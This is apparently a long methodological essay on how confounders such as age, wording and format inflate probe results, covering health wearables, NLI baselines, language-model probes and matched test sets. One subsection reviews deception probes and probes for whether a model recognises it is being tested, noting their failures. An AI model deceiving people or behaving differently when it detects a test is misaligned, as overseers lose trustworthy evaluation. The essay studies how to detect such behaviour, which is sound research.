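| Best representation alone | 9.28 |
| Best representation and demographics | 8.22 |

The paper treats the drop in error from 9.59 to 9.28 as evidence that the representation captures more than heart rate and body measurements combined. This evidence is weak, because the drop is no larger than the typical variation between folds. Two other representations had errors of 9.72 and 9.80, slightly worse than the 9.59 baseline.

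The last row is more convincing. Adding heart rate and its variability to demographics lowered the error only from 10.04 to 9.59, while adding the best representation instead lowered it to 8.22. The two weaker representations lowered it to about 8.6, so all three contain information about age that the heart rate features lack. A comparison with a predictor that uses the representation, demographics and heart rate features together is missing.

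As the paper acknowledges, though, the heart rate features were poor. Ten seconds contain only about ten heartbeats, too few to measure variability well. According to the same paper, Apple researchers predicted age with an error of 6.1 years from heart rate features averaged over 30 days, against 2.43 years for their full model. A different population explains some of the drop in error from 11.49 to 6.1 years, but probably not most of it. In a closely related Apple dataset, the middle half of participants were aged 30 to 49, which implies that guessing the average age for everyone would be off by about 11 years there too. A representation that far outperforms heart rate features from ten seconds might therefore have a much smaller advantage over features averaged over a month.

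A baseline variable can also influence the evidence for the representation. The benchmark reports that its age gap, meaning predicted age minus actual age, correlates with diastolic blood pressure at −0.188 after adjustment for age. The gap was computed with the predictor in the last row, which had diastolic blood pressure among its inputs, so the correlation could come from that input. A gap computed from the pulse alone would better test the benchmark's interpretation that the pulse reflects the ageing of the arteries.

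Some studies use a baseline that omits the most likely shortcut. *Wavelet-Driven Masked Multiscale Reconstruction for PPG Foundation Models*, a Samsung paper, compared a pulse representation with simple statistics of the same signal, but not with a predictor that used age and sex. The representation had an average AUC of 0.667 over 14 tasks, compared with 0.573 for the statistics. It also distinguished older people from younger ones much better (0.78 against 0.60), so a better estimate of age could explain some of its advantage in detecting high blood pressure (0.70 against 0.57).

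Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) compared Apple's behavioural model with a stronger baseline in *Beyond Sensor Data*. They trained the model on 27 hourly measurements, such as steps, heart rate and walking speed, from 161,855 people. The baseline used the average and standard deviation of each measurement, plus age, sex and BMI. The model's representation did better than the baseline on 39 of 47 medical conditions and medications, with a median gain of 0.017 in AUC.

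The eight exceptions were peripheral artery disease, coronary heart disease, cancer, osteoporosis, hip or knee replacement, hearing loss, thyroid disease and chemotherapy. Most of these become more common with age. The baseline included each person's exact age, while a probe on the representation estimated age with an average error of 3.67 years. This may be why the representation did slightly worse. Erturk and colleagues never combined the representation with age, sex and BMI, so we can't tell from their results whether it adds anything for those eight targets.

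The paper did report results within age groups, which should help separate age from other factors. For heart failure, the overall AUC was 0.824 for the baseline and 0.858 for the representation. Within three age groups, the baseline scored between 0.56 and 0.59 and the representation between 0.62 and 0.82. Apple's older pulse representation scored between 0.75 and 0.89. Taken at face value, these results mean that the baseline got most of its score from age and the representations did not.

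However, the baseline's overall AUC of 0.824 is inconsistent with its subgroup scores. Among white participants, its AUC was 0.624. They made up 80% of the test set and 86% of the heart failure cases, so about 69% of all pairs of one ill and one healthy person consisted of two white people. Even if the baseline had ranked every other pair correctly, its overall AUC would have been only about 0.74. The 0.824 must therefore come from a different predictor or a different calculation. If the representations' subgroup scores are sound, they still show that a representation can rank people of broadly similar age. But the oldest group includes everyone over 47, and the youngest had only about 29 cases.

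Outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy, because the terms of participants' consent prevent Apple from releasing the model. Without the model or the data, they can't try a better baseline. *Data-hugging shields proprietary AI models from research that could disprove them* makes a similar complaint about Apple's age predictor.

The most thorough recent example comes from sleep research. In *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2*, Thapa, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a representation from overnight recordings of the brain, heart, muscles and breathing. Combined with age, sex and BMI, it predicted 188 future diagnoses with a C-statistic of at least 0.75 in each of two health systems. The scores for dementia were 0.890 and 0.841, but on their own they are little evidence that the sleep recordings helped, because dementia depends so strongly on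 age.

The researchers therefore trained a second predictor on the recordings alone and used a likelihood-ratio test to check whether its score improved a model that already had age, sex and BMI. The test compares how probable the observed diagnoses are under the models with and without the score. Of the 188 conditions, 133 passed, including dementia and Parkinson's disease. The other 55 had a C-statistic of at least 0.75 without good evidence that the recording contributed anything, though some may have failed because they had too few cases. Another 119 conditions fell below 0.75 but passed a similar test and gained at least 0.03 over demographics in both health systems.

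### When the gain is only a second reading of age

A real improvement from B to B+H can come entirely from the confounder when the baseline measures it imperfectly and the representation supplies a second measurement.

Suppose the target is age plus random noise, each with a variance of 1, so that the target's variance is 2. Nobody has the exact age. The baseline has a reading of it with an error variance of 0.5. The representation contains another reading with an independent error of the same size, and nothing else. The R² for a reading with error variance v is its squared correlation with the target:

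R² = 1² / (2 × (1 + v))

For B alone, the error variance v is 0.5 and R² is 0.33. Averaging the two readings, which is the best way to combine them, halves v to 0.25 and raises R² to 0.40. The representation therefore appears to add 0.07 to R², even though it contains only age.

The effect shrinks as the baseline improves. This table shows what happens if researchers average several independent readings for the baseline and leave the representation as it is:

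| Readings in the baseline | R² of B | R² of B+H | Apparent added value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.429 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.455 | 0.462 | 0.007 |
| Exact age | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

The representation, H, can also beat the baseline, B, while still encoding only age. If H's error variance were 0.1 and B still had a single reading, H would score 0.45 and B would score 0.33.

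Significance tests don't prevent this mistake, because the improvement in prediction is real. In the first row of the table, a study of 100 people would typically give a p-value of about 0.001 for the representation's improvement over the baseline, and a larger study would typically give a smaller one. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) described this problem in psychology in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. They found that false claims of added value can become more likely as samples grow, because a large sample can detect even a small effect left over from imperfect control.

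Most medical studies record people's ages exactly, so age often poses little risk. The risk is greater for heart rate from a short recording, a single blood pressure reading, or smoking recorded as yes or no. For smoking, Google's baseline included only status, which doesn't distinguish a few cigarettes a week from forty a day. Apple's pulse representation could identify current smokers with an AUC of 0.859. If Google's representation also responds to the effects of smoking, some of its added value could come from better measuring how much people smoked.

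The first remedy is to measure the confounders more finely, using exact ages instead of age bands and cigarettes per day instead of smoking status. Splitting evenly distributed ages into two equal bands discards a quarter of their variance, and a representation that encodes age can recover some of the lost information.

The baseline also needs to be flexible enough to use all the information in demographics and heart rate. Suppose a measure of arterial damage averages 0 for people in their 40s, 0 for people in their 60s and 3 for people in their 80s, with equal numbers in each group. A straight line through age explains 75% of the variance between the groups. Adding a representation with a number that is high only for people in their 80s would raise this to 100%, even if the representation contained only information about age. A baseline that could fit a curve would also reach 100%. In the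 terms of conditional probing, a linear probe can't extract all the information in a person's age, so the improvement comes from the representation making that information usable.

Repeated readings reduce random error, as in the table. In *Smartwatch Photoplethysmography-Derived Heart Age via ECG-Guided Cross-Modal Pretraining as a Digital Biomarker*, averaging age predictions from 15 pulse recordings per person raised R² from 0.414 to 0.521, with most of the improvement coming from the first few recordings. The baseline should get the same benefit as the representation. Averaging a representation over a month but taking heart rate from one visit makes the trap worse.

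When better measurements of the confounder aren't available, researchers can also estimate it from the representation. For example, they can train a probe to predict heart rate, then add its held-out estimates to the baseline. If this improves the baseline as much as adding the whole representation does, a second measurement of heart rate is enough to explain the gain. This check can be too strict for age, because an age estimate from the pulse contains some of the vascular signal that a heart disease predictor is supposed to find. In the smartwatch study, people whose pulse made them look older than they were also tended to have stiffer arteries, with a correlation of 0.26 after adjustment for actual age.

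## Judging probes of language models against what the text gives away

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer. These vectors, called hidden states, are representations in the same sense as the 256 numbers from a pulse recording. Researchers fit probes to hidden states to test for information such as whether a statement is true, whether a request is harmful or how old the user is.

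The most obvious shortcut for a probe is wording. If the harmful prompts in a dataset mention weapons and the harmless ones don't, a probe can score well just by recovering which words were in the prompt. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested for this with naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short runs of words. Their accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% on most combinations of datasets, close to what the probes achieved. A high probe score on such data is therefore poor evidence that the model represents harmfulness itself.

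Some targets are harder to predict from word counts than others. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier based on words and word pairs reached an AUC of 0.904 for toxic text but only 0.83 for sentiment, where a probe scored 0.97. Word counts fail on phrases like "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine.

### Earlier controls

Researchers working on natural language inference were already comparing models with crude readings of the text. In this task, a model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on only the hypotheses in ten datasets. It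 beat always guessing the most common label on six of them, including the largest, SNLI, where it scored 69% against 34%.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses left clues to the label. They often wrote contradictions with words like "nobody" or "sleeping", and entailments by replacing a specific word such as "dog" with a general one such as "animal". The best of the three published models tested got 86.5% of the SNLI test set right. Its accuracy was 93.4% on the examples that a classifier that saw only the hypothesis got right, and 72.7% on the rest. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in hypotheses written by language models.

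A partial-input baseline like this detects datasets in which one part of the input gives away the answer, but it doesn't show that a model given the full input relies on that part. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested models on examples with edited contexts, chosen so that hypothesis-only models get them wrong. Models given the full input got most of them right.

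A low score can mislead too, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They added one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis, so that the pair of code words determined the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
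| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every code word appears equally often with each label, so a classifier that sees only one of the sentences can't use the code words to predict the label. A model that sees both sentences can use the code words to look up the answer without understanding either one.

Even a baseline given both sentences can miss this pattern. Suppose it adds up a weight for each word, with positive weights favoring entailment and negative weights favoring contradiction. Each of the six code words appears once among the three entailment pairs and once among the three contradiction pairs, so the two sets have the same total. Getting every pair right would require a positive total for the entailment pairs and a negative total for the contradiction pairs, so the baseline must get at least one pair wrong.

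Feng and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in SNLI itself. Their hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1%. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, removing 15% of the errors. For example, "camera" helped the classifier label "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, apparently because captions that mention a camera often describe people smiling at it.

A probe is also trained, so it could learn the task itself from whatever information the hidden states provide. One control is to leave part of the network untrained, with random weights, and fit the same probe to its output. If the score barely changes, training that part of the network contributed little to the score. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ran this comparison on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6%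 on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% when untrained layers processed the same word vectors. The gap was larger for grammatical links between words, at 84.5% against 79.9%.

The equal scores for parts of speech don't mean that the two representations are equally good. Hewitt and Liang also gave each distinct word a random label, chosen from the same 45 part-of-speech tags, that it kept wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which. The test resembles the one with shuffled diagnoses, with words in place of people. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task:

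| Probe and representation | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, ELMo first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The small neural network could have got most of its score by memorising words, so the linear probe is better evidence about ELMo. The last two rows suggest that the probe on the untrained layers relied more on word identity.

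Control accuracy, however, depends on the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that it dropped substantially when the same probes were used on a model with random weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a single label removes the ambiguity that makes real language tasks hard. For detecting shortcuts, the bigger problem is that a control task measures how much a probe can memorise, not how well the wording predicts the real target.

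### Floor, ceiling and headroom

To measure that directly, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each probe score between two reference points. The floor is the best score possible from a declared set of simple inputs, O. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input, I. For a numerical target T, they are:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

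Var(T | O) is the variance left in the target once O is known, and E averages it over the data. Each formula therefore gives the R² of an ideal predictor. The gap between the two is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A hidden state is computed from the input, so no probe on it can beat the true ceiling in the long run. The true floor and ceiling are usually unknown, so Garg estimates them by fitting linear models, boosted decision trees and small neural networks to O and to I, choosing the best model for each on validation data and scoring it on test data.

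An example comes from scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. A sequencing machine counts a gene's molecules in each cell. The counts vary partly because of sequencing depth, which is how thoroughly the machine reads each cell, and partly because the gene's activity differs between cells. The target measures how precisely the counts determine the gene's average activity, so it depends on both sources of variation. The simple input is sequencing depth, and any accuracy beyond what depth alone provides comes from information about biological variation in the gene's activity.

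| Cells | Floor | Ceiling | Probe | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human blood | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 57% |
| Pooled donors | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 52% |
| Breast tissue | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 28% |

For human blood, the calculation is (0.81 − 0.60) / (0.97 − 0.60) = 0.57. For the pooled donors, it is (0.57 − 0.13) / (0.97 − 0.13) = 0.52. scGPT's raw score is much higher for human blood, mostly because sequencing depth alone predicts more there.

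### When a lower score means less informative data

The ceiling matters most when the data change. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several simulated studies of the same effect. Each study had a result x and a sampling variance σ². The best weight for a study is 1/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of the true effect between studies. The networks weren't given τ², so they had to infer it from the spread of the results. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight.

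Garg then changed the simulation so that sampling noise dominated the results. The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which looks like a representation breaking down. But the ceiling had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09:

- Original data: (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78
- Changed data: (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82

The probe recovered about the same share of the available headroom. Headroom can shrink because the target depends less on the hidden quantity, which raises the floor, or because the input reveals less about that quantity, which lowers the ceiling. Here the ceiling moved much more than the floor, so the headroom shrank mainly because the input gave noisier evidence about the hidden quantity.

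Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, would miss this because it measures the gain over a baseline but not how large the gain could have been. With linear predictors throughout, the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 and the headroom, the largest possible gain, fell from 0.62 to 0.33, so the share recovered stayed at about 95%. The gain alone would suggest that the representation had lost about half its value.

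A stable share doesn't mean the network still works well. On the original data, the largest network's error was 1.03 times that of an ideal predictor that knew τ², and on the changed data it was 2.08 times. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because the network has to estimate τ² from noisier results, but its answers may also have become worse for reasons the probe doesn't detect.

### Four claims about language models

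Garg applied the method to four well-known claims about what language models represent. For three of them, the floor came from counts of short runs of letters or words, fitted on the same training examples as the probe. For the fourth, which concerns a model of the board game Othello, it came from summaries of the moves. Scores for places are R², and the others are accuracies.

| Target | Floor | Probe | Headroom recovered |
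|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Othello board, black or white (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello board, mine or theirs (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 27% |

The claim about places was that Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, represents their locations. Spelling alone predicts coordinates surprisingly well, presumably because places in the same region often have similar names. The probes still did much better than spelling on the world map. In New York City, the largest model's score was within the floor's margin of error and the smallest model's was only 0.22. Names there often include a borough or a number, so we can't tell from the scores whether the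 probes read a map of the city or just these clues. The original researchers had also found that their probes did only slightly better than chance on boroughs left out of training.

In Othello, placing a disc can flip some of the opponent's discs to the player's own colour. Researchers trained Othello-GPT only on sequences of moves and reported that it represents the board. Garg's floor is based on who placed each disc and doesn't account for flips. The linear probe for black, white or empty squares scored below this floor, so it provides no evidence that the hidden states contain the flips in that form. The floor's more flexible predictor doesn't fully explain the result, since a linear one scored 0.76. A linear probe got 99% right when the labels instead described each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the model does represent the flips, but relative to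 whose turn it is.

The results on truth depend on whether the probe is tested on a different kind of statement. For most datasets, predictions of truth from wording alone were close to chance, but for comparisons of numbers, word counts scored 97% to 99%. For a statement like "Seventy is larger than forty", a linear classifier can give larger numbers larger weights, add the weights of the two numbers, and subtract twice the weight of the number after "than". The result is positive when the statement is true. A probe trained and tested on these comparisons therefore shows little beyond what the wording already reveals.

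Those weights don't help judge whether a Spanish word has been translated correctly. When trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons and tested on translations, the wording classifier fell to chance, while the probes reached 97%. This is much better evidence that the hidden states contain something general about truth.

Other transfers went badly. When Garg trained the wording classifier only on "larger than" and tested it on "smaller than", it got every answer wrong. The published probe on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 got 7% right, as if it too had learned size instead of truth, and the probe on the 70-billion-parameter model got 55%. Probes trained on statements about cities and tested on the negated versions scored 75% and 37%. Both successful transfers used training data that included opposite forms of the same statements, which makes it harder for a probe to rely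 on size or another feature instead of truth.

The last claim was that a chatbot's hidden states contain a model of its user. The researchers had two language models role-play users of a given age, gender, education and social class. A classifier using word counts predicted these attributes with 92% to 98% accuracy, compared with 94% to 98% for the probes. When Garg trained the word-count classifier on one model's conversations and tested it on the other's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so some of the clues were specific to the model that wrote the text. The chatbot may still represent its user, but conversations written to display an attribute can't provide evidence that it does.

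### What the normalised score depends on

The choice of floor can reverse the conclusion. In Othello, a floor that uses only the position of the square and the move number scores 0.62, and the linear black-or-white probe recovers 33% of the headroom above it. When the floor also uses who placed each disc, the same probe recovers −30%, so it scores below that floor. Garg recommends declaring the floor before looking at the probe scores and, when no single choice is obvious, reporting several floors, ordered from least to most information used.

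Garg couldn't estimate the ceilings for the language-model claims, except for Othello, where the moves fully determine the board. Judging the other statements from their text requires knowledge that the probe's training data can't supply, so Garg set those ceilings to 1. If the true ceiling is below 1, the reported share is too low. But a better text classifier would raise the floor and reduce the share, so the percentages are only approximate.

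Small headroom also makes the normalised score unstable. For the user's education, the floor was 0.97 and the probe scored 0.96. That difference of about one percentage point gives a normalised score of −24%. It is better to compare raw scores in such cases, and also when the floor is far below chance, as in the switch from "larger" to "smaller".

A score above the text floor can also come from memory, computation or both. The language model's training data may have included a city's location, while the text floor is based only on the names in the probe's training set. A high normalised score for places shows that the hidden state supplies information that spelling doesn't, but not that the model has organised this information into a map.

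Finally, the score penalises a representation for discarding information that the simple inputs already provide, as does a direct comparison of H with B. Garg's remedy is to divide the gain from conditional probing by the headroom.

### Two studies that trained text baselines

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tested whether a model's hidden states contain information about what a request requires before the model starts to answer. Their probes made three yes-or-no predictions about each request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, such as by making a booking. A request counted as correctly classified only if all three predictions were right.

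The researchers trained three baselines on the same 1,600 requests as the probes. Two used counts of words or letters, and the third used E5, a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. On the main test of 920 requests, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 94.02% and the baselines scored 83.26% to 85.98%. The researchers then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that answering requires checking current inventory, but the answer is in the request.

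| Test | Probe | Best baseline | Difference | Headroom recovered (ceiling of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 94.02% | 85.98% | 8 points | 57% |
| Misleading wording | 60.45% | 38.64% | 22 points | 36% |

The other two baselines scored 35.91% and 37.27% on the misleading requests. The probe's lead over the baselines is good evidence that it uses more than surface wording, but its accuracy fell by 34 points, so wording still affects it a great deal. The lead grew in percentage points but shrank as a share of the headroom, which is a reason to report both.

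Other simple baselines can be stronger than a text baseline. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote sets of four physics problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail. In one set, each problem asks for the kinetic energy of an object and mentions a different area for the laboratory floor. The model Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly with all four areas, but the probability it assigned to the right answer was almost two thirds lower with the largest area than with the smallest. The researchers trained a probe to predict which sets would produce a substantial drop like this.

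The probe had an AUC of 0.760 on 135 sets, compared with 0.651 for a classifier on the words. A classifier using the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the model is about what comes next, scored 0.727. The difference of 0.033 between the probe and the entropy classifier had a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the results don't show which is better.

Mishra and colleagues also combined nine measurements that take little compute, including entropy and prompt length. Adding the hidden states raised the AUC from 0.705 to 0.772, a gain of 0.067 (interval −0.001 to 0.137). This gain may overstate what the hidden states add, because the combined baseline scored lower than entropy alone. The gain over the entropy classifier is only 0.045. The researchers also picked the best of 28 layers for the probe without adjusting the intervals for that choice.

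### Probes for deception and for recognising a test

Probes that detect deception or danger in a model's conversations need the same checks. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared its probes with a word-count classifier trained on the same synthetic conversations. The classifier did significantly worse than the best type of probe on the evaluation datasets, so that probe probably learned more than the vocabulary of the training data.

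Deception probes have done less well on text that keeps the surface features of deception without the intent to deceive. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) tested published probes on such text, including examples in which a model gave wrong answers as part of an open game, spoke as a medieval peasant with false beliefs, or translated someone else's lie. The probes often flagged these honest texts as deceptive. A word-count baseline might not have revealed the problem, because a probe can respond to falsehood or role-play without relying on particular words.

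*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) estimates a different kind of ceiling for deception probes. It trains a fresh probe on half of each evaluation dataset and tests it on the other half. If an existing probe does much worse than the fresh one, the hidden states contain usable information that the existing probe misses. But the fresh probe can also learn wording peculiar to that dataset, so a high ceiling should be compared with a text floor.

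A prompt's format can give away its label as much as its vocabulary can. Researchers have trained probes to detect whether a model's hidden states distinguish tests from ordinary use, typically by comparing benchmark questions with chat messages. Benchmark questions often have a rigid layout, such as multiple choice, so a probe can succeed by recognising the layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates format from purpose by also including tests written as casual conversation and ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Devbunova found that the usual probes mainly track format, but that probes trained on pairs that break the link between format and purpose recover a signal of whether the prompt is a test.

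## Matching the test data on the confounders

A baseline comparison doesn't show how much of a predictor's score comes from age and sex. A matched test set gives more direct evidence. Researchers leave the predictor as it is and change the people they test it on:

1. Train the predictor as usual and freeze it.
2. From the held-out people, select ill and healthy groups with the same mix of ages, sexes and other suspected confounders.
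3. Check that the confounders no longer predict the disease among the selected people.
4. Compute the score for these people, and for a random selection of the same size.

In the invented study from the first section, 200 of the 240 people with heart disease are over 60. Matching keeps all 240 and selects 200 of the 800 healthy people over 60 and 40 of the 960 younger ones. Age then has no connection with the disease in the matched data.

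| Points for irregular heartbeat | Points for being over 60 | AUC, everyone | AUC, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The last two predictors score almost equally well before matching, but the matched test shows that one relies more on age. Its matched AUC of 0.64 is lower than the 0.70 from heart rhythm alone, because the AUC also compares people of different ages. For example, this predictor ranks a healthy 70-year-old with a regular heartbeat above an ill 50-year-old with an irregular one. A matched score therefore measures how well a predictor works when age is uninformative, and a predictor that uses age can score lower than its other information would allow.

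### Choosing and checking the matches

When there are only a few yes-or-no confounders, researchers can use exact matching, which pairs each ill person with a healthy one who has the same value on every confounder. Two people rarely match exactly on age, weight and a dozen other variables, so researchers often accept near matches. They can set a maximum difference, called a caliper, such as two years for age. They can also combine all the variables into a single distance, or match on the propensity score, which is the probability of having the disease predicted from the confounders alone.

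Stratified evaluation doesn't discard anyone. It divides the test set into groups, such as age bands, computes the AUC in each, and averages the results:

stratified AUC = Σ (ill × healthy × AUC) / Σ (ill × healthy)

"Ill" and "healthy" are the numbers of ill and healthy people in each group. The result is the chance that the predictor correctly ranks an ill and a healthy person from the same group. All the predictors in the table that use heart rhythm score 0.70 on this measure, including the one that relies mostly on age. The groups need to be narrow, because a band such as "over 60" still contains a wide range of ages.

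Scores for individual groups can be useful too. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues studied models that predict a tumour's molecular markers from pictures of the tissue. Some markers tend to occur together, so a model can predict one by detecting signs of another. The models' accuracy varied substantially with the status of these other markers. The analysis covered more than 8,000 samples from four types of cancer, according to The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable Shortcuts*.

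After matching, the usual check on a numerical confounder is the standardised mean difference:

SMD = (mean in ill − mean in healthy) / √((s²ill + s²healthy) / 2)

Here s is the standard deviation in each group. By convention, an SMD above 0.1 indicates a meaningful imbalance.

Kafentzis and Arvaniti (2026), in *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening*, checked a public dataset of voice recordings from people with and without COPD, a chronic lung disease. The original study described the two groups as matched on age, with averages of 72.04 and 72.13 years, but those figures seem to be averages over recordings. One 80-year-old without COPD supplied 306 of the 1,246 recordings. When each person was counted once, the people with COPD were 7.7 years older on average. Without the 80-year-old, the standardized mean difference (SMD) in age was 0.726.

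They then paired each patient with the closest unused control within two years of age, and repeated this 2,000 times in random order. The SMD fell to 0.026. They also recommend reporting the confounder's AUC on the matched data, because two groups can have the same average age but different age distributions. Age alone had an AUC of 0.510 and sex 0.479, so neither was informative.

A predictor using 49 voice features scored 0.696 on everyone and 0.717 on the matched pairs. A predictor using only age fell from 0.709 to 0.531. A predictor using age, sex and the voice features fell from 0.712 to 0.626, much like the last row of the table above. The result for the voice features is encouraging, but there were only about 24 pairs, and the 95% interval for the 0.717 score ran from 0.552 to 0.859.

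The bootstrap for such an interval should draw whole pairs. When Kafentzis and Arvaniti drew patients and controls separately, 73% of the samples had an absolute age SMD above 0.1, compared with 2.4% when they drew whole pairs.

A significance test is a poor check on balance, because small samples rarely give significant differences. *Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT* describes a study of a congenital heart defect in which matching on age and sex cut 79 patients and 69 controls to 42 of each. Staff had used a higher X-ray tube voltage for 8 of the matched controls and 2 of the matched patients. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.09), yet a classifier using voltage alone would have an AUC of 0.57.

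### Hip fractures and hospital routines

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, showed how much the choice of matching variables matters. They used a network trained on everyday photographs to turn each hip X-ray from a New York health system into 2,048 numbers. They compressed these to ten and fitted a linear classifier to detect fractures, so the detector was a probe on a frozen representation. Similar probes could predict 19 other variables, including the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00.

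The full test set had 5,970 X-rays, 207 of them with a fracture. For each of the 207, the researchers selected the most similar X-ray without a fracture. They measured similarity with Gower's distance, which scales the difference on each variable to between 0 and 1, then averages across all the variables.

| Test set | X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| Random X-rays without a fracture | 416 | 0.77 |
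| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 416 | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 411 | 0.52 |

The patient variables were age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall. The hospital variables included the department, the scanner and whether the order was a priority. Researchers who had matched only on age and sex would have found almost no drop in performance and might have concluded that the detector recognised fractures. With every variable matched, the detector did about as well as guessing. The 95% interval ran from 0.46 to 0.58, so a slight ability to detect fractures is still possible.

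The priority label partly reflects a doctor's suspicion of a fracture, so it may be a consequence of the injury. But a detector that responds to a visible break should still work when doctors suspected a fracture in both groups, so this can't easily explain a score of 0.52.

A baseline comparison supports the same conclusion. The hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image gave no improvement (p = 0.97). Adding the image to the patient and hospital variables together did raise the AUC, from 0.87 to 0.91. But the 0.87 baseline did worse than the hospital variables alone, so it probably made poor use of its inputs. Some of the hospital data were also missing, and the image may have helped fill the gaps.

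Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a fracture detector that another group had built in Adelaide. It scored 0.99 both with random controls and after full matching. The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, so some confounders may have remained. But they would have to be very informative to produce 0.99, since all the hospital variables in New York together reached only 0.89. The Adelaide detector probably recognised fractures. It was trained on about twice as many images as the New York model, and 12% of them showed fractures, compared with 3% in New York. Its input was also an image of the hip joint at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, whereas the New York researchers had shrunk the whole X-ray to 299 × 299, which may have erased the finer cracks.

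### COVID-19 from the sound of a voice

By July 2022, 93 papers had reported evidence that AI could detect COVID-19 from voices, coughs or breathing, and 44 of them gave scores above 0.90. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, tested this for the UK government on 67,842 people with laboratory test results, 23,514 of them positive. Each person recorded themselves reading a sentence aloud, coughing and breathing out sharply. With a random split, a pretrained audio network fine-tuned on the sentence recordings had an AUC of 0.846.

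Recruitment had created a strong link between symptoms and infection. Many participants came through the national testing service, where most people took a test because they felt ill. Infected people without symptoms seldom had reason to get tested, so few of them joined. Other participants came through a survey that tested a random sample of the population, which brought in many uninfected people without symptoms. The table shows how well a yes-or-no question about symptoms would identify infected people in three groups. The researchers gave the population figures as an illustration.

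| Group | Infected people with symptoms | Uninfected people with symptoms | AUC of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the study | 96% | 27% | 0.85 |
| General population | 65% | 20% | 0.73 |
| Matched test set | 93% | 93% | 0.50 |

In the study, asking people about their symptoms worked as well as the network. A network could therefore perform this well by detecting a cough or a blocked nose, without using any sound specific to COVID-19.

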